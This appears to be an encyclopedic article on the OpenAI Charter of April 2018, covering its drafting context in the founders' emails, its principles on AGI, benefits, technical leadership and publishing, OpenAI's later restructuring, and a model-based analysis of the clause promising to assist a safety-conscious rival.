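# The OpenAI Charter of April 2018: its commitments, drafting context and reception

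## OpenAI in early 2018 and how the Charter was written

The OpenAI Charter is a one-page statement of principles that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in San Francisco, published on 9 April 2018. In it, OpenAI states that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI here means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The commitments come under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. The best known is the assist clause, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

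In early 2018, OpenAI was a nonprofit. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others had started it in December 2015 to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, and Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX. Brockman, an engineer, and Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher, led the technical work. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the organisation added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which became a public benefit corporation under a restructuring announced in October 2025, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

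The Charter is a separate document from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, though the names are easy to confuse. Lawyers sometimes call a certificate of incorporation a "corporate charter", and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the new statement as a "company charter" the day after it came out. A certificate of incorporation creates a corporation in law and states its purpose, whereas the Charter set out how OpenAI meant to pursue a purpose it already had. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a public appeal to hold OpenAI to its nonprofit purpose, also distinguishes the two. It bases its legal argument on the text of the Articles of Incorporation, another name for the certificate, and cites the Charter as a statement of principles.

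### The 2017 talks on a for-profit company

Much of the evidence about the Charter's background consists of emails that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines messages from the court record with messages that OpenAI released itself. Because OpenAI was a party to the case, its selection needs some caution, though the messages are dated and often include Musk's own words.

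The trouble began with the cost of computing. In June 2017 Sutskever reported to Musk that researchers had learned to use hundreds of processors together on a single experiment. Until then a large cluster had let a company run more experiments but not bigger ones, so academic laboratories could still compete with Google. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times its former size. A month later he asked to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He expected spending to grow exponentially after that, and thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware.

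Donations were not on that scale. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) put the nonprofit's total receipts at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. According to the same account, the founders realised in 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". Sutskever's email of July 2017 gave a lower estimate, so the later figure may partly reflect hindsight, but donations fell short of both.

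Musk and the others therefore discussed a company that could take investment. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces the exchanges. On 13 July Brockman reported Musk's view that the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. On 21 July Brockman proposed three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat leading human players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that it was time for the next step.

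The talks failed over control. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. In an email of 13 September he proposed appointing four directors himself and giving Brockman, Sutskever and Altman three seats, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly, and that he would be content with a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. Two days later his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose.

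Sutskever and Brockman were not reassured, and on 20 September they wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", although OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They also had questions for Altman, because they did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He said they could either leave and start something themselves or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would not fund it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Within two days, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman had said they would keep the nonprofit.

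Both sides have since told this story in court. Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk testified that he had supported a for-profit entity but objected to "stealing the charity", according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), which also reported the jury's verdict for OpenAI. The quarrel is relevant to the Charter because the founders had spent that September arguing about who might end up controlling AGI, and seven months later OpenAI publicly pledged not to enable uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

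### Musk's warning and Brockman's reply

Keeping the nonprofit did not solve OpenAI's funding problem. Over the winter the founders considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Altman warned Musk on 21 January 2018 that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about it, and by the end of the month Musk had refused to support it.

On 31 January Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, and the strongest universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded the count to OpenAI's leadership within the hour, writing that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The only remedies he could think of were a major expansion of OpenAI, a major expansion of AI work at Tesla, or perhaps both. He was also unhappy with how OpenAI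 was being run, and wrote that unless this changed, his engagement would "drop to near zero" and he would publicly reduce his association with it.

According to OpenAI's own timeline, which condenses these events, Musk said in January that OpenAI would fail unless it merged into Tesla. In his email of 31 January, he still listed expanding OpenAI as an option. He dropped that option early the next morning. He forwarded a message in which Karpathy suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and he called Tesla the only path that could hope to rival Google.

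Brockman had replied in the meantime, late on 31 January. He argued for a major expansion of OpenAI, with custom hardware, a very large data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. Under the heading "Moral high ground", he called this OpenAI's biggest tool and listed four things the organisation must do to keep it. All four have a counterpart in the Charter.

| Brockman to Musk, 31 January 2018 | Nearest commitment in the Charter, 9 April 2018 |
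|---|---|
| Try to remain a nonprofit; "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity" | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity"; no promise to remain a nonprofit |
| Put more effort into safety and refuse "a down-to-the-wire race" | Do the research that makes AGI safe; the assist clause, prompted by concern about a late race |
| Give governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice" | Cooperate with policy institutions and share policy research; no mention of governments |
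| Be seen to provide "public good to the research community" | Provide "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI" |

The phrase about fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in another party's interest, is almost the same in both texts, but Brockman tied it to staying a nonprofit, a condition the Charter omits. His remarks on racing are close in spirit to the assist clause. He wanted OpenAI to convey a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War slogan for preferring defeat to annihilation, and wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". But he did not suggest that OpenAI should help a rival to win. The match on policy advice is looser still, though OpenAI was giving such advice by April. Nine days after the Charter appeared, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. *Written Testimony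 of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) concentrates on ethics, the workforce, and measuring and forecasting AI.

The email shows that these ideas, and one phrase almost word for word, were circulating among the leadership about ten weeks before the Charter. That doesn't make it a draft of the Charter, since Brockman was answering a donor who had threatened to walk away, and nothing in the message refers to a document for publication. Brockman also saw a practical use for the ideas. A sceptic could conclude that the principles were a recruiting and fundraising device, but he could have held them sincerely and still noticed that they helped. The email isn't enough to tell which was the case.

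### Musk's departure and the search for investors

Musk's exit became public three weeks later, on 20 February, in the post *OpenAI supporters* (OpenAI, 2018). OpenAI welcomed new donors, including the games executive Gabe Newell and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and said that Musk would leave the board but continue to donate and advise. It explained that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict". The post also contains the first public notice of the Charter. OpenAI wrote that it was preparing for a "next phase" with more spending on people and computing, and that in the coming months it would "articulate the principles" with which it approached that phase.

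The stated reason was true but incomplete. Musk did intend to pursue advanced AI at Tesla, and by OpenAI's later account he told the staff so at a farewell meeting the same day. But the post left out the failed negotiation over control, Musk's complaint about management, his belief that OpenAI could not catch Google, and the proposal to make OpenAI part of Tesla, all of which appear in the emails. A reader of the post would have thought the departure was routine. In 2026, Altman testified that Musk's departure was a morale boost for employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach, Michigan Public reported.

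Musk's departure from the board was announced before the paperwork was complete. OpenAI later said that he left in February 2018, but on 25 March Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that he was "still technically on the board" and needed to send Altman a one-line resignation backdated to 20 February.

In the same note, Zilis reported that the coin offering had been dropped and that Altman was now working on an instrument through which four or five large companies could invest, "with a return capped at 50x" if OpenAI ever built an AGI that made money. She wrote that the companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons". On 23 April, two weeks after the Charter came out, she wrote again to say that Altman planned to raise the money through an unusual subsidiary and wanted a first round within four to six weeks. This plan led to the capped-profit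 company that OpenAI announced in March 2019, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment.

So OpenAI was planning for outside investors while it finished the Charter. This gives some context for the Charter's statement that OpenAI anticipates "needing to marshal substantial resources" and will act to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. In April 2018 the public knew only of donors. The planning may also explain why the Charter omits Brockman's hope of remaining a nonprofit, although this explanation does not appear in any email. In January, Brockman had urged that OpenAI try its best to stay a nonprofit, but in the same message he told Musk of a "very large appetite for investments".

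### Who wrote the text

On 2 April Altman emailed Musk the full text, copying Zilis, under the subject line "The OpenAI Charter". He said OpenAI planned to release it the following week and asked for any thoughts. Musk replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later. He therefore saw the commitments before publication and raised no objection, though this does not make him an author.

By 2 April the document was nearly finished. It already had its four headings and the assist clause, including the example of a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The draft defined AGI slightly more narrowly than the final version, but the other later changes were stylistic, such as replacing "assiduously" with "diligently". Most of the drafting must therefore have happened earlier, and the published emails cover only the end of it.

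OpenAI names no author for the Charter. The preface says it reflects a strategy "refined over the past two years" and feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. Older documents support the claim about the strategy. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and Musk answered "Yup"; the Charter likewise says OpenAI expects to publish less for reasons of safety and security. On a mission page preserved in the grant files of the funder Open Philanthropy, OpenAI wrote that being at the forefront of the field would let it influence the conditions under which AGI is created. The Charter's section on technical leadership, which has no equivalent in Brockman's list, rests on the same reasoning. The mission page is undated, so it is unclear which text came first. The programmer Simon Willison compared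 the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings and found that in 2018 it deleted a sentence about wanting to share its plans and capabilities openly.

Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now heads its competitor Anthropic, is the only person with a reported connection to a particular commitment. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI drew on documents compiled by staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The newsletter Tech Brew reported that Amodei's notes show he advocated a "merge and assist" clause in the Charter, meaning the assist clause. If he argued for including it, he must have done so before 2 April 2018, when the clause was already in Altman's draft.

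The report is plausible, and it would explain the one large idea in the Charter's safety section that is missing from Brockman's email. But it is Amodei's own record of his part, and he could have pressed for the clause without writing it. It is still not known who wrote which sentence, or which outsiders gave the feedback that OpenAI acknowledged.

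## What the Charter says about AGI, benefits, leadership and openness

Before the Charter's four headings, OpenAI wrote that it would "commit to the following principles", but the statements under those headings vary in strength. In some OpenAI promises to do something, in others it says it will "strive" towards a goal, and in others it only predicts what will happen. The table sorts the main statements, except the assist clause.

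| Wording in the Charter | Kind of statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI" | Aim | Abandoning the attempt and helping nobody else |
| "commit to use any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all | Promise, once OpenAI has such influence | Using the influence for a narrower group |
| "avoid enabling uses" that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power" | Promise, in force at once | Supplying a system for such a use |
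| "anticipate needing to marshal substantial resources" | Forecast | AGI turning out to be cheap |
| "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" | Promise of effort | Accepting a conflict that OpenAI could have avoided |
| "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" | Claim about what influence requires | A laboratory behind the frontier having real influence over AGI |
| "strive to lead" in areas that fit its mission and expertise | Aim | Not trying |
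| "committed to providing public goods" | Promise | Ceasing to provide any |
| "expect" that safety and security will reduce publishing | Forecast | Publishing as much as before |

### An economic test for AGI

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns only the work a system can do, so a system could qualify without understanding what it is doing, being conscious or resembling a human brain.

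The draft of 2 April 2018 referred to "economically-valuable creative work", but the published Charter dropped "creative". A system that surpassed people at research, design and writing but could not handle routine jobs would have met the draft definition and might fail the published one. A system that took over driving, assembly and data entry but invented nothing might meet only the published definition. The published definition is also a little easier to apply, because it does not require deciding which work is creative. The emails that later became public do not explain the change.

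If a system does most office work better than people but no physical work, whether it is AGI depends partly on how "most" is measured. If office work accounted for 60% of wages but 45% of working hours, and the system outperformed people at nine-tenths of it, the system would cover a majority of all work by wages (54%) but not by hours (about 40%). The answer could also change over time. If machines made office work cheap, physical work would become a larger share of what people pay for, and OpenAI did not say whether to measure against the economy of 2018 or a later one.

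"Outperform" is also unclear. A system might be faster and cheaper than an accountant but make more mistakes, and it could be compared with a typical accountant or a very good one. A system that needs a person to set every task and check every result is closer to a tool than to a "highly autonomous" system, but "highly" allows some supervision without specifying how much.

The definition of AGI later had financial consequences. The Not For Private Gain open letter (2025) pointed out that Microsoft, a major investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI. The definition therefore limited what Microsoft could use, but the Charter doesn't specify who decides when a system counts as AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that under new terms agreed in October 2025, Microsoft keeps its access through 2032, including to AGI models, and an independent panel verifies whether a model is AGI.

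### Building AGI as a means

OpenAI says in the Charter that it will try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but will also "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" in doing so. Building AGI is therefore a means to the mission. Brockman said in a 2019 interview, quoted in Not For Private Gain, that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

It is less clear whether the mission would be fulfilled if a rival built safe and beneficial AGI with little help from OpenAI. Humanity would have the outcome OpenAI wanted, but the sentence also requires that OpenAI's work aided the rival. OpenAI could point to its published research, though a test that loose would let it take credit for almost any good outcome. Helping a rival whose AGI proved harmful would not fulfil the mission, because the AGI has to be safe and beneficial.

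Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that in its tax filings the nonprofit at first wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". In 2021 it changed this goal to developing and deploying such technology itself. In the 2024 filing it cut the whole statement to the Charter's mission sentence, without the definition of AGI. That sentence has the strongest legal basis of anything in the Charter, because OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, as amended in April 2020, gives its purpose in nearly the same words.

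### The duty to humanity and who can enforce it

The promise about harmful uses covers AI as well as AGI, so it applied from the day OpenAI published the Charter. But the word "unduly" allows some concentration of power without specifying how much, so both supporters and opponents of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon could cite the Charter. A supporter could argue that a democratic government needs the best systems to prevent a worse concentration of power elsewhere, while an opponent could answer that the contract strengthens an institution that is already very powerful. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that can halt the release of a model, reviewed the contract.

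The fiduciary duty to humanity is hard to enforce because humanity cannot go to court, as the beneficiary of such a duty normally can. In practice, public officials must enforce it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in California. Private citizens have a much harder time enforcing the duty. In April 2025, California refused Musk relator status, which would have let him sue in the state's name.

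This power comes from charity law and the certificate of incorporation, and would exist without the Charter. It applies to the nonprofit's directors and reaches the business only as far as the nonprofit controls it. Not For Private Gain warned that in a public benefit corporation, which must balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests, only the shareholders can sue over that balance. The duty to humanity is therefore enforceable only if an elected official chooses to act and the nonprofit still has enough control over the business for enforcement to matter.

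### Substantial resources and conflicts of interest

OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit. The word "minimise" implies that some conflicts will remain. The sentence also omits the founding aim of working "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", although OpenAI kept that phrase in its tax filings until the 2024 filing.

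The Charter's first test came in March 2019, when OpenAI set up the capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter "always comes first", even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

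These were serious safeguards, and they gave the Charter a place in binding contracts, but they did not remove the conflict. Investors whose returns were still below a cap of 100 times their investment had the same reason to want profit as any other shareholder, and employees now had a financial stake in the company's growth.

OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025. Its original December 2024 plan would have let a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in fields such as health care and education. After pressure from the two attorneys general, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, but it still removed the profit caps. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

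The change matters most if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable. If a first-round investment of $10 million had grown 150-fold under the 2019 terms, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $500 million. With ordinary shares, the investor would keep all $1.5 billion, and the Foundation would gain only through its own stake.

The Charter also lost some of its precedence. The 2019 agreements put it first without limiting this to safety and security issues. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the new company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, but its directors have to set aside shareholders' interests only on safety and security issues and may weigh profit against the mission on other matters.

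OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, contains its fullest defence. GPT-3, its 2020 language model, had needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion. Many potential investors had declined to invest because OpenAI could not offer ordinary shares, and others had made their money conditional on a new structure. The lawyers argued that without the money, AGI could end up in the hands of a few companies with no charitable mission. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, added that the company's success would now raise the value of the Foundation's stake and pay for its philanthropy, starting with a $25 billion commitment.

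Critics had already replied that OpenAI's structure was meant to involve competitive disadvantages, and that OpenAI's winning would help humanity only if it were a better winner than its rivals. They had also asked why a simpler share structure required the nonprofit to give up control. The final deal suggests it didn't, since OpenAI dropped the caps and kept the nonprofit in charge. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the critics called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. They regretted that the mission did not take precedence in areas such as lobbying, and warned that the warrant might lead the nonprofit to favour speed over caution.

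Their main worry was that nearly the same people sit on both boards. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest" (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the deal gave the safety committee a fairly active role, but that much depended on who its members were and how close they were to OpenAI.

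The record since then is mixed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. In September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano became the second Foundation director without a seat on the company's board, leaving nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment one year after the deal, cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and another director hold shares. These shareholdings are the kind of conflict that OpenAI promised to minimise, though they don't prove that anyone acted improperly.

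OpenAI can argue that it has kept that promise by keeping conflicts of interest as small as its need for capital allowed, but it has accepted larger conflicts than it had under its 2019 structure.

### The argument for technical leadership

OpenAI says its need for capital follows from its third principle, that to be effective it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient". The organisation that builds AGI decides how carefully to test it and whom to give it to, so a laboratory that wants AGI to be safe has most influence if it builds AGI itself or comes close. *Not For Private Gain* criticises the company but describes this part of its strategy in much the same way.

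But a safety-minded entrant can speed up the race it is concerned about. Its results show competitors what is possible, its fundraising draws more money into the field, and its staff may leave to found rivals. OpenAI's history partly fits this pattern. Musk later started a competitor, xAI, and Amodei now heads another. Either might have entered the field anyway, so this evidence is only suggestive.

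The founders' reply predates OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". If the race is coming regardless, adding a careful laboratory speeds it up only a little and makes it somewhat more cautious, and the assist clause is meant to stop that laboratory from racing to the end.

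That reply holds only if OpenAI's entry did not speed up its rivals much and OpenAI remained more careful than they were under the same pressure. Nobody could have known in 2018 whether either condition would be met. *Not For Private Gain* disputes the second condition, citing reports of rushed safety testing and a broken promise to give a safety team 20% of OpenAI's computing power.

The principle also makes the promise on conflicts of interest harder to keep. OpenAI's lawyers quoted the "cutting edge" sentence in their 2025 letter before explaining why the company needed outside investors. Because OpenAI set no limit on how much it may spend to stay at the frontier, it can use the sentence to justify almost any amount of fundraising and the further conflicts that come with it.

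### Publishing less

At its launch, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. In the Charter, it said it was then publishing most of its AI research, but predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important, though it did not promise to share more of it. Its firm commitment was to "public goods", which could mean many things besides papers.

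OpenAI's staff had been working on the security case for some time. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) surveyed how attackers might use AI for hacking, drone attacks and propaganda. Three of its 26 authors, Clark, Amodei and Michael Page, worked at OpenAI. The report called for new norms around openness, starting with risk assessments before publication in areas of special concern, and proposed exploring licensing models with central control over access.

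There was also a commercial argument for secrecy. In the message about attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which Musk forwarded to Brockman and Sutskever, Karpathy warned that a laboratory too poor to compete might make things worse by publishing, since Google could copy its advances and apply them at a larger scale. The Charter mentions only safety and security. OpenAI's leaders knew of both arguments, though that doesn't show that the stated reason was insincere.

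The first public test was GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published that February, announced that the laboratory would withhold the full model of 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training), along with the training code and data. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It quoted the Charter's forecast and called the decision an experiment.

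OpenAI then released the model in stages: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full version in November. The pauses gave outside researchers time to study the risks:

- **Persuasion.** In a Cornell survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead.
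- **Misuse.** Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while admitting that it could not know of every threat.
- **Replication.** By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2.

Opinion on the decision was divided. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that developers have to consider how people might misuse what they release. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2 (2019)* made the case for release but did not claim to settle the question. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release (2023)* noted that some experts still recommended releasing models in stages.

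The lack of visible misuse is also inconclusive, because the model may have been fairly harmless, the delay may have helped, or the misuse may have gone unnoticed. Replication shows that withholding a model gains only limited time, which is roughly what OpenAI had claimed in February. OpenAI also published a detection tool and a large set of sample outputs, in keeping with the Charter's emphasis on sharing safety research.

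GPT-2 was a relatively easy case, because OpenAI said in March 2019 that it was working only on new technology, not commercial products. Once a laboratory sells its models, security and commercial advantage can both favour secrecy. Outsiders cannot easily tell which reason was decisive, and the Charter gives them no way to check.

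## The promise to stop competing and assist another project

The promise to assist another project also relies on OpenAI's own judgement, and keeping it would require a much larger sacrifice than withholding a model. OpenAI is concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI" before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" and offers one example of a triggering condition, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

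To qualify, a rival must be both safety-conscious and value-aligned, though OpenAI defines neither term. Safety-consciousness concerns how the rival works, and value alignment concerns what it wants AGI for. A careful laboratory that meant to serve only its shareholders would meet the safety condition but presumably not the values condition. The reverse would be true of a generous but reckless one.

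The rival must also be close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI. The two-year example makes "close" more precise, but it is only an illustration, since OpenAI introduces it with "might be".

OpenAI's own duty also has two parts. It must stop competing with the rival and start assisting it, and doing only one would break the promise. OpenAI does not explain what assistance means. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, list several possibilities, including a merger, a joint venture, and moving staff from building AGI to safety research. OpenAI would give up far more under some of these than others. It also does not say who would decide whether a rival qualifies, or on what evidence. Because the details depend on an agreement, the rival has to consent too, and it might refuse if it is worried about its secrets.

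The clause makes AGI safer only if five conditions hold, each of which is open to objection: racing to build AGI reduces safety, OpenAI's withdrawal reduces the pressure to race, OpenAI can identify the leading project in time, that project's values are good enough, and OpenAI keeps its promise even when doing so is against its interests.

### Does racing make AGI less safe?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first, so precautions slow a team down. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands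 for enmity. When *μ* is high, skill matters more than risk-taking.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, *n* teams each choose a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

The result assumes that cutting precautions speeds up development and that finishing first matters a great deal. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) examined both assumptions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while they were working at OpenAI. They acknowledged that companies entering a market late often do better than the pioneer, because they can learn from its research. They also argued that drug companies, which gain from being early, do not race to the bottom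 on safety because regulation, liability and market forces make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

They thought these forces were weaker in AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on other people. That is a good reason to accept the premise for 2018. Stricter regulation would weaken the premise and make the assist clause less necessary.

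### Other competitors

Even if racing is dangerous, OpenAI can withdraw only itself from the race. In the model, with *μ* and *e* still at 1 and no information about capabilities, the chance of disaster falls only from 80% to 75% when one of five teams withdraws. But when one of two teams withdraws, the race ends and the remaining team has no reason to skimp on safety.

When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over second place divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. In an invented example, the leader's capability is 0.9, OpenAI's is 0.7, a third laboratory's is 0.65, and enmity is 1. OpenAI's withdrawal would raise the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.25, or to 0.6 if the third laboratory's capability were only 0.3. The clause is therefore most useful when OpenAI is a close second and everyone else is far behind.

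This calculation leaves out OpenAI's help, which could widen the lead further. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. They found one exception to the rule that fewer teams are safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

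### Recognising the leader in time

Applying the two-year example requires forecasting a technology nobody has built. OpenAI would need to know how far a rival had come, including in unreleased work. The Charter predicts that security concerns will reduce OpenAI's own publishing, and if other laboratories also published less, OpenAI would have less evidence just as the decision became urgent.

More openness about progress could help if it leads a team to stop, but it is harmful if every team carries on. In the model, two teams with *μ* and *e* at 1 face a one-half chance of disaster when they know nothing about capabilities, and a two-thirds chance when they know everything about them, because a team that discovers a close competitor has more reason to cut corners.

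AI development may also have no decisive endpoint. Askell and colleagues pointed out that it could be a perpetual race in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another. A rival could then lead for years without "success" ever clearly occurring, and OpenAI could always reply that the time to step aside had not come.

The timing also came up in a public exchange in 2022, when Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher, cited the clause to rebut the claim that the laboratory was unaware of the dangers of racing. One commenter replied that stopping at the last minute was a lot better than nothing, but asked why the same concern had not influenced OpenAI's earlier decisions. The commenter argued that releasing GPT-3 had shown everyone that large language models worked and had shortened the time left for safety research. They also asked how OpenAI would know that the odds had passed 50%, and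 proposed applying the clause whenever OpenAI would otherwise decide to start racing.

Hilton's narrower point stands, since OpenAI must have thought about races to write such a clause. But the clause requires no restraint until a rival is close. The commenter's alternative has the advantage of depending on OpenAI's own intentions, which OpenAI knows better than a competitor's progress, but companies rarely describe what they are doing as racing.

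### How good the rival has to be

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the rival's values. OpenAI and one rival are trying to build AGI. The rival is ahead and would win a race with probability 0.6. The chance of catastrophe is 0.2 if both race and 0.1 if OpenAI assists the rival. A catastrophe is worth 0, safe AGI built by OpenAI is worth 1, and safe AGI built by the rival is worth *v*.

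If OpenAI races, the expected value is 0.8(0.6*v* + 0.4). If it assists, the expected value is 0.9*v*. Assisting is better when 0.9*v* is greater than 0.48*v* + 0.32, which means that *v* must be above about 0.76. OpenAI should then help a rival whose AGI would be somewhat worse for the world than its own, because the gain in safety makes up for the difference. Changing the assumptions moves the threshold:

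| Rival's chance of winning a race | Chance of catastrophe if OpenAI assists | *v* must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 (no gain in safety) | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

If assisting a rival would not improve safety, OpenAI should do it only when the rival's AGI would be better than its own. A rival with a commanding lead could be much less admirable and still merit assistance, since OpenAI would probably lose anyway. This is a reason to wait until the leader is obvious, but by then there may be less time to use the help, and the gain in safety may be smaller.

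The answer also depends on whose interests *v* measures. Brockman said in 2019 that OpenAI's mission doesn't require it to build AGI itself. If so, *v* is close to 1 for any rival with good intentions. For a shareholder in OpenAI, a rival's success might be worth almost nothing.

OpenAI would have to judge whether a competitor was "value-aligned", and people tend to think their own aims are better than their competitors'. Askell and colleagues listed several obstacles to cooperation, including the mistaken belief that interests conflict more than they do. "Value-aligned" is loose enough that OpenAI could refuse to assist another project because of that belief.

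### Keeping the promise when it is costly

Askell and colleagues cited the clause as an example of a step a company might take to avoid a harmful race, but ceasing to compete is a much larger sacrifice than the cooperation they recommended. In their paper, companies cooperate by maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, which they can do while competing hard on research.

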